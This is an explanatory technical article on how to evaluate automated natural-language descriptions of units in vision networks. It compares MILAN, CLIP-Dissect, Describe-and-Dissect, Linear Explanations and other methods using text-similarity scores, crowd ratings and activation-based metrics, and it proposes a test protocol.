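Researchers usually use one of two methods to check whether people would agree with a machine's description, since an agent's log records only how the agent reached its description. Some measure how similar the machine's description is to those that people wrote for the same unit. Others show people the unit's exemplars and ask whether the machine's description fits them.

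### What BERTScore measures

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* reports a test of the first kind for MILAN, using a text-similarity measure called BERTScore. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed BERTScore for machine translation and image captioning. Older measures counted shared words, so they gave "people like visiting places abroad" a higher similarity to "people like foreign cars" than they gave "consumers prefer imported cars".

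BERTScore compares meanings instead. A language model turns each word into a vector that also depends on the words around it. BERTScore then matches each word with the word in the other text whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to its own. In this example, which uses invented similarities, a person wrote "long thin objects" and the machine wrote "thin lines".

| Machine's words | "long" | "thin" | "objects" | Best match |
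|---|---|---|---|---|
| "thin" | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| "lines" | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Best match | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.91 | |

Precision is the average best-match score for the machine's words, here 0.94, and recall is the same average for the person's words, 0.92. BERTScore usually refers to the F1 score that combines the two, here 0.93.

That looks like near-perfect agreement, but raw scores for English are high even for unrelated texts. PyPI's *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, the page for the measure's software, warns that good and bad matches get very similar numbers. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled version,

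rescaled score = (raw score − b) / (1 − b),

where b is the average score of a million random pairs of sentences. A random pair then scores about 0 and an identical pair scores 1. An example on the software's page scores 0.959 before rescaling and 0.759 after, which implies that b is about 0.83. On that scale, "thin lines" drops from 0.93 to 0.59.

MILAN's published scores range from 0.27 to 0.52, so they are almost certainly rescaled. A score of 0.35 means that the wording is, on average, about a third of the way from random to identical, not that 35% of the descriptions are correct.

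Descriptions with similar wording can also predict different images. For one AlexNet unit, the human description was "horizontal lines" and MILAN's was "diagonal lines". These probably score well because they differ only in the direction. Zhang and colleagues showed that BERTScore tracks human judgement on the outputs of 363 translation and captioning systems, but those outputs were mostly full sentences, and MILAN's descriptions are usually a few words long.

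### How well MILAN matches its annotators

Hernandez and colleagues trained MILAN on the human descriptions of all their networks except one, then tested it on the one left out. The table compares it with two older methods and with MILAN's captioner without the correction for common phrases. The last column gives the average BERTScore between different people's descriptions of the same unit.

| Network left out | Compositional Explanations | Network Dissection | Captioner alone | MILAN | Between annotators |
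|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-152, Places365 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

MILAN scores highest on every network, but part of its lead may come from matching the annotators' style. It was trained on descriptions from the same pool of annotators who wrote the human labels, whereas Network Dissection returns dataset labels and Compositional Explanations returns logical formulas. On three of the four networks, the captioner alone accounts for most of the lead over Network Dissection. BERTScore cannot distinguish whether the captioner describes the images better or only matches the annotators' wording more closely.

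The near-zero scores for Compositional Explanations are even harder to interpret. Mechanical Turk annotators don't write formulas like "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", so an accurate formula can still score badly. Hernandez and colleagues also point out that this method used a smaller vocabulary than the version of Network Dissection they tested, and that its long formulas lower its precision.

Surprisingly, the last column shows that MILAN's descriptions match the annotators' descriptions more closely than the annotators' descriptions match one another. One possible reason is that the BERTScore software can compare the machine's text with the closest of several human descriptions. If Hernandez and colleagues used this option, MILAN had to match only one of the three annotators, while the annotators' figure is an average. The other possible reason is that MILAN writes typical phrases, which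 are moderately close to what every annotator wrote.

The same exemplars can have several fair summaries, so low agreement does not mean that the annotators were careless. For the networks not in the table, agreement was 0.26 and 0.24 on the two versions of the image generator BigGAN and 0.23 on the vision transformer DINO.

Hernandez and colleagues also tested how well MILAN transfers to other kinds of network.

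| What changes | Training units | Test units | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 90% of one network | the other 10% | 0.28 to 0.52 |
| architecture | AlexNet | ResNet-152 | 0.28 |
| architecture | ResNet-152 | AlexNet | 0.35 |
| architecture | convolutional networks | DINO | 0.34 |
| dataset | ImageNet networks | Places365 networks | 0.30 |
| dataset | Places365 networks | ImageNet networks | 0.33 |
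| task | classifiers | BigGAN | 0.34 |
| task | BigGAN | classifiers | 0.27 |

MILAN's scores fall, though not to zero, when it describes a network it wasn't trained on. The drop is clearest for BigGAN, from about 0.51 after training on the same network to 0.34 after training on classifiers. The 0.51 may be high partly because the annotators described BigGAN's units with a smaller vocabulary, which is easier to imitate. They used 1,062 distinct words for the 2,048 units in one BigGAN layer, compared with 1,970 for the same number of units in a ResNet-152 layer.

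Some of MILAN's failures on unfamiliar networks are errors, such as "noodle dishes" for a unit whose exemplars include brass instruments. Others are vague descriptions, such as "similar color patterns" for sea life. Hernandez and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check of their models, not direct evidence that MILAN is reliable for interpreting networks.

### The constant answer

Bai and colleagues, who developed Describe-and-Dissect, later used MILANNOTATIONS to compare description methods. No method scored higher than a baseline that labelled every unit "depictions". The test covered 103 ResNet-152 units for which at least two of the three annotators had written similar descriptions, so it already left out many of the units with the most disagreement.

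The table shows the averages under three measures of text similarity. The first two compare whole phrases, using CLIP's text encoder and a general sentence encoder called mpnet. The third is BERTScore without rescaling.

| Label | CLIP text encoder | mpnet | BERTScore, raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.739 | 0.197 | 0.837 |
| MILAN | 0.770 | 0.139 | 0.847 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.777 | 0.109 | 0.849 |
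| "depictions" for every unit | 0.786 | 0.250 | 0.854 |
| Another annotator's description | 0.788 | 0.122 | 0.848 |

Overall, "Depictions" outperforms every method on all three measures and the other annotators on two. In the last stage of the network, however, Describe-and-Dissect scores slightly higher on two of the measures.

Giving every unit the same description can score higher than describing each one specifically, because a specific description risks matching few of the human labels when people disagree. The next example uses real annotations of one unit but invented similarity scores.

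| Machine's label | "chains, poles and animals" | "long, thin objects" | "brown snakes" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "snake bodies" | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| "depictions" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

"Snake bodies" is close to one person's answer and far from the other two. "Depictions" is somewhat similar to all three, so its average similarity is higher, although it is uninformative about the unit. If only the closest human answer counted, "snake bodies" would score higher, at 0.50 to 0.25.

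To estimate how large this effect can be, suppose many people describe a unit, an encoder turns each description into a vector of length 1, and pairs of descriptions have an average cosine similarity of ρ. The squared length of the average vector is then about ρ, so its length is about √ρ. This is also the average cosine similarity between the individual descriptions and a text whose vector points in the same direction as the average. With mpnet, ρ is 0.12 and √ρ is 0.35, so such a text could score almost three times as high as a real person's description. "Depictions" scores 0.25, which suggests that its vector is fairly close to the average direction for many units.

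Bai and colleagues conclude that the annotations are too noisy to serve as correct answers. The similarity measures are part of the problem too. With the same units and annotations, CLIP-Dissect ranks first of the three methods under mpnet and last under the other two measures. Raw BERTScore also works poorly for short labels. On output units, where the correct label is a class name, Describe-and-Dissect scores 0.829 under it and MILAN 0.821, a much smaller gap than under mpnet.

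Hernandez and colleagues did not test a constant label under their settings, so the result does not show that MILAN's own scores are worthless. But without that baseline, nobody can say how much of a score such as 0.35 a constant label would have achieved.

### Asking people whether a description fits

Rating studies avoid the problem of wording because raters compare the description with images. In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng had two evaluators judge the labels of 500 random units, 50 from each of five layers in both a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-18. The evaluators saw the ten images that activate each unit most and answered "yes" if the label fitted most of them, "maybe" if it fitted about half or was too generic, and "no" otherwise.

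Oikarinen and Weng report that the labels were a good match for 65.5% of the units, but this figure is an average that counts "yes" as 1 and "maybe" as 0.5. The two evaluators gave the same answer for 68.4% of the units, and nearly all their disagreements involved a "maybe". Given these figures, the share of "yes" answers was at most 58% and could be as low as 32%. The average score was highest in the first layer, at about 0.81 for both networks, and lowest in the third stage of the ResNet-18, at 0.41.

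In a larger study on Mechanical Turk, three workers rated each label from 1 to 5, for up to 200 units per layer. CLIP-Dissect's labels averaged 3.57. Oikarinen and Weng also had workers rate labels picked at random from the concept set, and these averaged 2.61. CLIP-Dissect's average is therefore only 40% of the way from the random-label average to a perfect 5.

Bai and colleagues used a similar design to compare four methods. They drew 200 random units from each of the four stages of a ResNet-50 and 50 from each stage of a ResNet-18. For each unit, each of three workers saw ten exemplars, rated all four descriptions from 1 to 5, and then chose the best one.

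| Method | ResNet-50, rating | ResNet-50, chosen as best | ResNet-18, rating | ResNet-18, chosen as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 12.7% | 3.33 | 12.6% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13.3% | 3.14 | 13.3% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23.1% | 3.52 | 19.4% |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 50.9% | 4.14 | 54.7% |

Describe-and-Dissect leads by a large and similar margin on both networks. Bai and colleagues discarded about a quarter of the 3,000 responses because the description the worker chose as "best" was not among those they had rated highest. This is a sensible attention check, but the share of responses discarded also shows how noisy such data are.

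The choice of images is a bigger concern. Workers saw the images that Describe-and-Dissect selects by mean activation, so they judged its descriptions against much the same images it had described, whereas MILAN describes a different set. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that images chosen by maximum activation would probably have suited MILAN better, and that no single choice is fair to every method.

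### What people cannot tell from exemplars

The MILANNOTATIONS annotators saw only images that activated the unit they were describing. If a unit responds to grass only near animals, a person and a machine could both write "grass", and comparing their descriptions would not reveal the mistake.

Oikarinen and Weng found a case of such a shared mistake. The human annotators and CLIP-Dissect both wrote "underwater" for the early-layer unit that probably responds to blue. Underwater photographs are blue, so the exemplars fit both descriptions. Testing the unit on a photograph of a blue car would help distinguish them, but asking more annotators would not, because they would all see the same pictures.

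Ratings have the same weakness. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that ratings measure only recall, the share of a unit's top images that the description fits. "Objects" fits nearly any set of photographs, so a worker who answers the question literally has to agree with it. Having workers choose the best of four descriptions partly corrects for this, but only if one of the other three is specific and right.

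Descriptions also tend to fit less well for images just below a unit's highest activations. For the units that CLIP-Dissect described best, Oikarinen and Weng found that the labels matched the top 0.1% of images well, but many images in the top 1% and 5% were only loosely related to them. Labels for colours continued to fit better than labels for objects. When Oikarinen and colleagues later had workers judge images from across the whole activation range, CLIP-Dissect scored higher on average than Describe-and-Dissect, the reverse of the order in the table.

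### Why human judgement is still worth having

These problems come mostly from what people were shown and how their answers were scored. People can also judge a description well on images that do not activate the unit, if they are shown them. The later study included such images and asked workers a simpler question, whether a named concept appears in each image. A computer then compared their answers with the unit's activations.

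Human answers also help check automatic scores. A simulation with SigLIP could favour Linear Explanations because the method uses SigLIP to choose its concepts. In the crowd study, the method still came first on both networks when Oikarinen and colleagues left SigLIP's estimates out of the final labels, which is better evidence than a second automatic score would have been.

Descriptions are also meant for people to use. A phrase fails if a radiologist cannot tell which scans it refers to, even if a model can use it to predict activations well. Crowd workers are a poor substitute for specialist readers. They mislabelled about 13% of images even for clear concepts such as "lizard", and Oikarinen and colleagues warn that, because crowd workers lack specialist knowledge, they may favour simple descriptions over accurate technical ones.

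A comparison with human labels is much more informative with a few easy-to-add controls. When the comparison measures text similarity, these are the score from giving every unit the same label and the agreement between annotators, both calculated in the same way as the method's own score. When people rate the labels, the controls are randomly assigned labels and exemplars that none of the competing methods selected. Adding some weakly activating images would also let raters reject a label such as "underwater" for a unit that responds to blue.

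## Scoring a description over the whole range of activations

Once people or a model have judged which images a description fits, a formula combines those judgements with the unit's activations. The choice of formula can change which description scores highest. Oikarinen and colleagues show this with six probing images and a unit that responds to pets. The unit is active on two dogs and a cat, and inactive on a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

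As before, recall is the share of activating images that the description fits, and precision is the share of fitting images that activate the unit. Here, intersection over union (IoU) is computed over whole images instead of pixels.

| Description | Images it fits | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| pet | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
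| animal | 6 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

"Animal" fits all three activating images, so it has the same perfect recall as "pet". "Dog" misses the cat, but both images it fits activate the unit, so it has the same perfect precision as "pet". Only IoU gives "pet" the highest score without a tie, because missing an activating image and fitting a non-activating one both lower IoU.

### Why rating the top images measures recall

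Let a_i be 1 if image i is among the unit's top images and 0 otherwise, and let c_i be 1 if raters say that the description fits image i. Then

recall = Σ a_i c_i / Σ a_i and precision = Σ a_i c_i / Σ c_i.

In a typical rating study, people see the K images that activate a unit most, and the score is the share of those images that the description fits. That share is the sum of c_i over the K images, divided by K. Since a_i is 1 for these images and 0 for all others, the share equals Σ a_i c_i / Σ a_i, which is recall. Images with a_i = 0 do not affect the score, so in the pets example it would be the same whatever the raters thought of the bear, the monkey and the flamingo.

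Studies that ask for one rating of a whole group of top images roughly measure recall, but more coarsely. They are popular largely because they need few labels. Recall requires labels for perhaps ten images per unit, whereas precision and IoU require labels showing where else the concept appears.

Some papers call this quantity precision because they treat the unit as a detector of the concept, rather than the description as a predictor of the unit. It is therefore worth checking which images a study labelled before comparing its "precision" with another's.

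### Removing and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the pets example into two tests for any scoring formula. Both start with a list of images that a correct description fits.

- **Missing labels.** Delete each positive label with a probability of one half. The list now resembles that of a description that is too narrow, as "dog" is for the pets unit.
- **Extra labels.** Add positive labels to random other images until there are about twice as many as before. The list now resembles that of a description that is too broad, such as "animal".

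Either change makes the description worse, so its score should fall. A formula passes if the score drops by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units. Oikarinen and colleagues applied this standard to real units from eight vision and language settings, and to idealised units that match a concept perfectly.

The table below shows 13 of the 18 metrics tested. The percentages are the shares of real units whose score fell, averaged over the eight settings. The last column also accounts for the idealised units.

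| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| AUC, as in INVERT and CoSy | 52.8% | 100.0% | no |
| Mean activation difference (MAD) | 59.8% | 99.3% | no |
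| WPMI | 95.9% | 58.8% | unclear |
| Correlation on half top, half random images | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| Spearman (rank) correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | no |

AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. The curve shows precision at each level of recall as a cut-off moves down a ranking of the images by how well the description fits them. None of the five metrics left out of the table passes.

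Precision falls for about half of the units in the missing-labels test because deleting labels at random shifts it up or down by chance. Accuracy and rank correlation do badly in both tests because most images neither activate the unit nor show the concept, and these images dominate the score.

The tests use random labels, whereas real mistakes usually involve labels related in meaning to the correct one. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on a vision transformer's output units with real subclasses and superclasses, and the same five metrics passed. Passing is only a minimum requirement, and some metrics pass by wider margins than others. For the output units of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, deleting labels lowered IoU and F1 in only 57% of cases. For hidden units, the "correct" description was the class label with the highest IoU, which probably helped those two metrics.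 Correlation fell for at least 97% of units in every setting.

Correlation also did best in a second comparison, on units whose function is known. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pairing of a unit with a concept and measured how consistently the correct pairs scored highest, where 1 is perfect. Correlation averaged 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, F1 and IoU 0.81 each, MAD 0.70, and recall 0.67. Most of the units tested were output units, so the exact order may differ for hidden units.

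Cosine similarity can change when a constant is added to every activation, a flaw that neither sanity check reveals. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of a set of bird-attribute units, cosine similarity's score in the second comparison dropped from 0.90 to 0.04, while every other metric's score stayed the same. A constant shift has no functional importance, because the next layer can cancel it. Correlation avoids the problem by subtracting each list's mean before computing the cosine.

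### Rare concepts

AUC and MAD work reasonably well when a concept is common but fail when it is rare. For example, suppose a pets unit is tested on a larger, hypothetical probing set of 10,000 images. It outputs 1 for 50 images of dogs and 50 of cats, and 0 for everything else, including 100 images of other animals.

| Description | Precision | Recall | IoU | AUC | MAD | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
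| dog | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.71 |
| pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| animal | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.70 |

(MAD here is the plain difference between the two means, without CoSy's division by the standard deviation.)

"Dog" misses half of the images that activate the unit, yet its AUC is 0.997. The AUC compares the activation of each dog image with that of each of the 9,950 other images. Only 50 of those are cats, which activate the unit as much as dogs do, and the dog image has the higher activation in every other comparison. MAD has the same problem, since the 50 cats raise the average activation of the 9,950 images by only 0.005.

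In general, if a unit is active on a fraction γ of the images and a description covers half of them, the AUC falls short of 1 by

γ / (4 − 2γ).

The loss is 0.17 when half the images activate the unit, 0.0025 when one in a hundred does, and 0.00025 when one in a thousand does. The loss in IoU is 0.5 in all three cases. On real units, noise can easily hide a difference in the third decimal place.

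An AUC in the other direction measures how well the description separates active from inactive images, and it has the opposite bias. For "animal" it would be 0.995, because the 100 extra animals are a small part of the 9,900 inactive images.

Concepts in this field are usually rare. Each ImageNet class accounts for 0.1% of the validation images, and sparse autoencoders are trained so that their features are rarely active. An AUC near 1 for such a feature is therefore weak evidence that the description covers everything the feature responds to.

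AUC and MAD suit tests with generated pictures, such as CoSy. These tests count only the generated pictures as showing the concept, although some of the control photographs may show it too, and the missing labels hardly affect either score. The same insensitivity prevents the scores from revealing when a description is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision with generated pictures and recall with real photographs, then combining the two into an F1 score.

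Even correlation can fail if the images are badly chosen. To score descriptions of GPT-2 neurons, OpenAI drew half of its test samples from the highest activations and half at random. Oikarinen and colleagues imitated this with 25 samples of each kind, and correlation then failed the extra-labels test. When a concept is rare, 25 random images will seldom include one that fits the description but doesn't activate the unit. Oversampling strong activations is acceptable only if the calculation corrects for it.

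### A crowd study over all images

*Beyond Top Activations* (CVPR 2026) applies such a correction to human judgements. It is the final version of *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. Mechanical Turk workers saw a description and 15 images at a time and selected those that showed the concept. The score is the correlation between the resulting labels and the unit's activations over the whole probing set.

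Labelling all 50,000 ImageNet validation images for one description would cost about $600, and evaluating a few thousand units could cost about a million dollars. A small random sample would often miss rare concepts. If a concept appears in 0.1% of images, a sample of 180 has an 84% chance of containing no examples of it.

The researchers used importance sampling instead. A correlation is an average, taken over all images, of the activation multiplied by the label, after both have been standardised. Images for which this product is large affect the average most, so the ideal sample draws each image in proportion to the size of its product. Nobody knows the labels before the study, so SigLIP supplies a rough guess. The method then works as follows:

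1. Mix the SigLIP-guided probabilities with uniform ones, in a ratio of 80 to 20.
2. Draw images using the mixed probabilities and have people label them.
3. Weight each answer by the image's uniform probability divided by its actual one. An image that was 20 times likelier than usual to be drawn counts one-twentieth as much.

The uniform part gives every image at least a fifth of the chance it would have under uniform sampling, so no weight can exceed 5. An image that SigLIP misjudged can still enter the sample without dominating the result.

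Rater errors also add to the cost. The study estimates that workers gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time. These errors are especially damaging for rare concepts. Suppose 50 of 50,000 images show a lizard and three workers vote on each image, with independent errors. The majority would be wrong about 13% of the time, so it would apply the lizard label to roughly 6,700 images without a lizard and about 43 of the 50 with one.

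Bayesian pooling replaces the vote with the probability that the concept is present, given the workers' answers and a prior estimate. The table below applies the formula to three workers who each err 23% of the time. It uses two priors: the study's uniform prior, which assumes a concept is present in 5% of images, and 60%, a hypothetical SigLIP estimate for one image.

| "Yes" answers out of three | Majority vote | Pooled, 5% prior | Pooled, 60% prior |
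|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | present | 66% | 98% |
| 2 | present | 15% | 83% |
| 1 | absent | 2% | 31% |
| 0 | absent | 0.1% | 4% |

When a concept is usually absent, two "yes" answers out of three are weak evidence that it is present, and the pooled label reflects this. The same answers are fairly convincing if SigLIP already assigns the concept a high probability.

According to *Beyond Top Activations*, importance sampling reduced the number of images needed about 13-fold, and pooling reduced the number of ratings needed per image about threefold. Together they cut the study's cost about 40-fold, from roughly $90,000 to $2,160. This covered 1,000 unit-description pairs, with 180 images per pair and three workers rating each image.

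### Which descriptions came first

The researchers first scored the methods with SigLIP alone, then had crowd workers evaluate the best five. They drew 100 random units from each of two layers, the last stage of ResNet-50 and the MLP neurons in the last layer of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Each method could use only one concept or phrase per unit, which removes Linear Explanations' usual advantage of combining several. The table gives average correlations, and the crowd columns use the SigLIP prior.

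| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP alone | ResNet-50, crowd | ViT-B/16, SigLIP alone | ViT-B/16, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.180 | 0.297 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.136 | 0.185 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.147 | 0.134 | 0.117 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.099 | 0.150 | 0.126 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.118 | 0.105 | 0.090 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | – | 0.034 | – |
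| MILAN | 0.092 | – | 0.019 | – |

Linear Explanations came first on both networks. The researchers say this is because it is the only method in the crowd study fitted to the whole range of activations. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect concentrate on strongly activating images, which tends to make their descriptions too specific. The descriptions also vary more in quality from unit to unit. Neither method beat the simpler ones overall, although MAIA scored slightly higher than INVERT on the vision transformer. MAIA also gave the best description of one ResNet-50 unit, "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature."

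Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect is less secure than it looks in the table. With the uniform prior, which leaves SigLIP out of the final labels, Linear Explanations scored 0.126 and CLIP-Dissect 0.102 on ResNet-50. On the vision transformer, they scored 0.102 and 0.093. Neither difference is statistically significant. Linear Explanations also chooses its concepts by correlation, the same measure the study uses to score them.

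A test that did not use correlation ranked the methods similarly. For each class in a new dataset, the researchers found the ResNet-50 unit whose description was closest to the class name and measured how well that unit detected the class. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, units found through Linear Explanations had an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.76 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.75 for INVERT and 0.70 for Describe-and-Dissect. On Places365, Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect tied at 0.73.

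The study covers two networks, both trained on ImageNet, and one late layer in each. Network Dissection might do better in earlier layers or on a scene classifier, where Broden's labels are more suitable. Methods based on language models might do better on sparse autoencoder features, which tend to respond to fewer unrelated things. The study also ran Describe-and-Dissect with a small Llama model instead of its original GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the vision transformer, the researchers studied only the token that represents the whole image, so methods that need an activation map received a flat one. This may partly explain why Network Dissection and MILAN scored very low there.

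### What a correlation of 0.2 means

The best average correlations in the crowd study were around 0.2. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that a linear fit explains, so a description with a correlation of 0.2 explains about 4% of the variation in its unit's activations.

For a rare concept and a unit that is simply on or off, the correlation is close to √(precision × recall). In the example with 10,000 images, "dog" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so the correlation is about √0.5, or 0.71. A correlation of 0.2 could mean that the description fits a fifth of the activating images and that a fifth of the images it fits activate the unit. It could also mean that every image the description fits activates the unit, but that these make up only 4% of the activating images. Precision and recall are worth reporting alongside the correlation because they distinguish these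 cases.

Graded activations lower the score further. A yes-or-no label such as "dog" predicts the same activation for every dog, so even a correct label cannot score 1 if the unit responds more strongly to some dogs than to others.

Part of the low score also comes from the measurement. For Linear Explanations on ResNet-50, the same ratings gave a correlation of 0.122 with majority votes, 0.126 with the uniform prior and 0.180 with the SigLIP prior. A correlation of 0.2 is therefore comparable with others from the same study, but not with one from a study that pooled its ratings differently. The workers also agreed only modestly, scoring 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for the vision transformer on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three of the researchers reached 0.77 on a smaller validation task.

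The unit itself may be the main obstacle. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) argue that, for language models, a score based on predicting activations from a description depends on both the quality of the description and how interpretable the feature is. In the crowd study, ResNet-50's unit 108 responds to trains and invertebrates, so no single ordinary phrase would score well. Several vision transformer units scored above 0.5, including one that seems to respond only to ibex and mountain goats. An average of 0.2 thus covers some good descriptions and many poor ones, so a user needs the score for each unit.

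### Descriptions that cover only strong activations

A method's developers could object that they never meant to describe weak activations. Someone searching for a unit that detects watermarks may only need to know what activates it strongly. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* accepts that labelling units from their extreme activations is a good approximation for many purposes, but argues that it misses valuable information at other activation levels.

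Oikarinen and Weng found that the 100 (the number CLIP-Dissect uses) images that activate a ResNet-50 channel most make up 0.2% of the validation set and account for 1.5% of the channel's effect on accuracy and loss. Each of these images therefore matters about eight times as much as an average one, but over 98% of the effect comes from the other images.

It is reasonable to limit a description to strong activations, but it should still be tested on more than the top images. "This unit responds strongly to pets" implies that pictures of pets activate the unit strongly and that other images do not. The limited claim needs a stated threshold, such as the top 1% of activations. IoU or F1 can then measure how closely the images above the threshold match all the images that fit the description. "Animal" would still score lower than "pet", and the description would not be penalised for failing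 to predict weak responses.

### A test protocol

The following procedure suits a new set of descriptions:

1. **State the claim.** Decide before scoring whether each description should predict the whole range or only activations above a given threshold.
2. **Set images aside.** Use several thousand images that resemble the model's training data and played no part in writing or choosing the descriptions. Keep their natural proportions, because adding extra strong activations without a correction distorts the score.
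3. **Label every image.** Have a model such as SigLIP estimate whether each description fits each image. It should differ from the model that wrote the descriptions, and a sample of human labels should confirm that it recognises the concepts.
4. **Score.** Use correlation for the whole range, or F1 for a claim about strong activations. Report precision and recall at a stated threshold in both cases.
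5. **Compare with nearby descriptions.** Score a broader and a narrower phrase for the same unit, such as "animal" and "dog" for "pet", and a description taken from another unit. If the broader phrase scores as well, the evidence does not support the more specific one.
6. **Look at the errors.** Read the description against images from every part of the activation range. EleutherAI does this for language-model features, drawing activating examples from the deciles of the activation distribution and adding twenty random examples that do not activate the feature.
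7. **Add people where it matters.** For units that affect a decision, collect ratings with importance sampling and pool them. In the crowd study's validation, SigLIP alone was the better choice below about 100 ratings per description, a mixture of SigLIP and human ratings was best up to about 1,000, and human ratings alone were best above that. Specialist images need specialist raters.

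## Characteristic errors and how to detect them

Two descriptions can have the same low score for different reasons. Oikarinen and colleagues think that most real failures are descriptions that are either too generic or too specific. A description is too generic if it fits images that do not activate the unit, as "animals" does for a unit that responds only to dogs. It is too specific if it misses images that activate the unit, as "black cat" does for a unit that responds to all cats. Leaving out a context makes a description too generic, since "bird" fits many images that do not activate a flying-bird unit. Leaving out a second concept that the unit responds to makes the description too specific.

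Some labels miss images that activate a unit and also fit images that do not. Suppose 100 images activate a spider-web unit, 80 of them also show a spider, and the probing set has another 80 images of spiders without webs. The label "spider" misses 20 activating images and fits 80 that do not activate the unit, so its recall is 0.8 and its precision is 0.5. These scores show that the label is poor, but correcting it requires knowing what kind of mistake the method made. Such mistakes are usually accidental, but someone can also deliberately alter a model so that descriptions of its units are misleading.

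### Companions and surroundings

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (CSP) describes a sparse autoencoder feature that responds to spider webs but that older methods labelled "spider" or "garden spider". Nearly all the images that activate it most show a spider on a web. But the fifth-strongest shows a web without a spider, so checking the label against each image could have revealed the error. Pictures generated from the two spider labels did not activate the feature strongly, while pictures of spider webs did. CSP probably found the right label because its contrastive images included spiders and insects but no webs.

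Any method that relies on exemplars alone can mistakenly name something that co-occurs with the true cue, which need not be an object. In the skin-lesion study, one feature's exemplars were magnified close-ups, and several methods labelled it "trichoscopic close-up", after the imaging technique. The contrastive images were taken with the same technique but activated the feature only weakly. CSP labelled it "longitudinal nail streaks" instead. This suggests checking labels against images that resemble the exemplars but activate the unit weakly. If a label fits those images equally well, it probably names something that co-occurs with the cue.

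Running a second method is another easy check. SemanticLens labeled one ResNet-50 unit "resort area", Linear Explanations labeled it "palm", and CSP labeled it "thatch palm", all using the same list of words. Pictures of thatch palms activated the unit most. "Resort area" describes the usual scenery around them and "palm" is a broader category, so the disagreement was a good reason to look more closely.

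A method can also describe something outside the region where the unit is active. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* gives an example from the vision transformer DINO. Annotators described the highlighted regions as "the crowd", but MILAN produced "athletes". MILAN's mask leaves some information about the surroundings, which may have included the players. Ferrando and colleagues found that VLMs given a heatmap on the full photograph make similar mistakes. CLIP-Dissect has no information about location.

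Describing only the active regions and comparing the result with the original description can reveal this error. If the two differ, the next step is to test the unit on a crowd without athletes and on athletes without a crowd. This test is needed because the surroundings sometimes do affect a unit, as with the one that responds to grass only near animals.

### Vague descriptions and wrong names

MILAN wrote "similar color patterns" for a unit in the image generator BigGAN whose exemplars annotators described as "sea life". *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* attributes such vague descriptions to concepts missing from the captioner's training data. Oikarinen and Weng found the same problem when they compared versions of MILAN. One trained only on units from ImageNet networks described a bus unit in a scene classifier as "vehicles", while one trained only on scene classifiers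 had trouble with spiders.

Captioning each exemplar separately can also produce vague descriptions. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* lists the 20 most common words in its explanations across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset, and most of these words are generic. The prompt may be partly responsible, since it asks the captioner to describe the texture, shapes and colours in each patch. A language model given only such captions has little information about what the objects are.

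A vague description of a unit can fit every exemplar, so checking it against the exemplars will not reveal the problem. A better test is to use the description to predict the activations of other units in the same layer. If it predicts them about as well as it predicts its own unit's activations, it contains little information about that unit.

A description can name the wrong object. MILAN described one AlexNet unit as "noodle dishes", but an annotator saw "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects". The annotator's list suggests that the unit responds to several kinds of object, perhaps because of their colour, so no single object name would be right. Asking a second vision-language model whether the description fits each of the unit's exemplar images would probably expose the error, because it wouldn't fit most of them.

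An apparent captioning error may sometimes come partly from the unit itself. In a test with known facial attributes, Meissen and colleagues got the description "Dark/Black Lipstick" for a direction trained to detect red lipstick. The direction may not track red lipstick perfectly and could also respond to other dark lipsticks. Scoring both names on new images would show which one better predicts the direction's activations.

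### Missing meanings and unnecessary details

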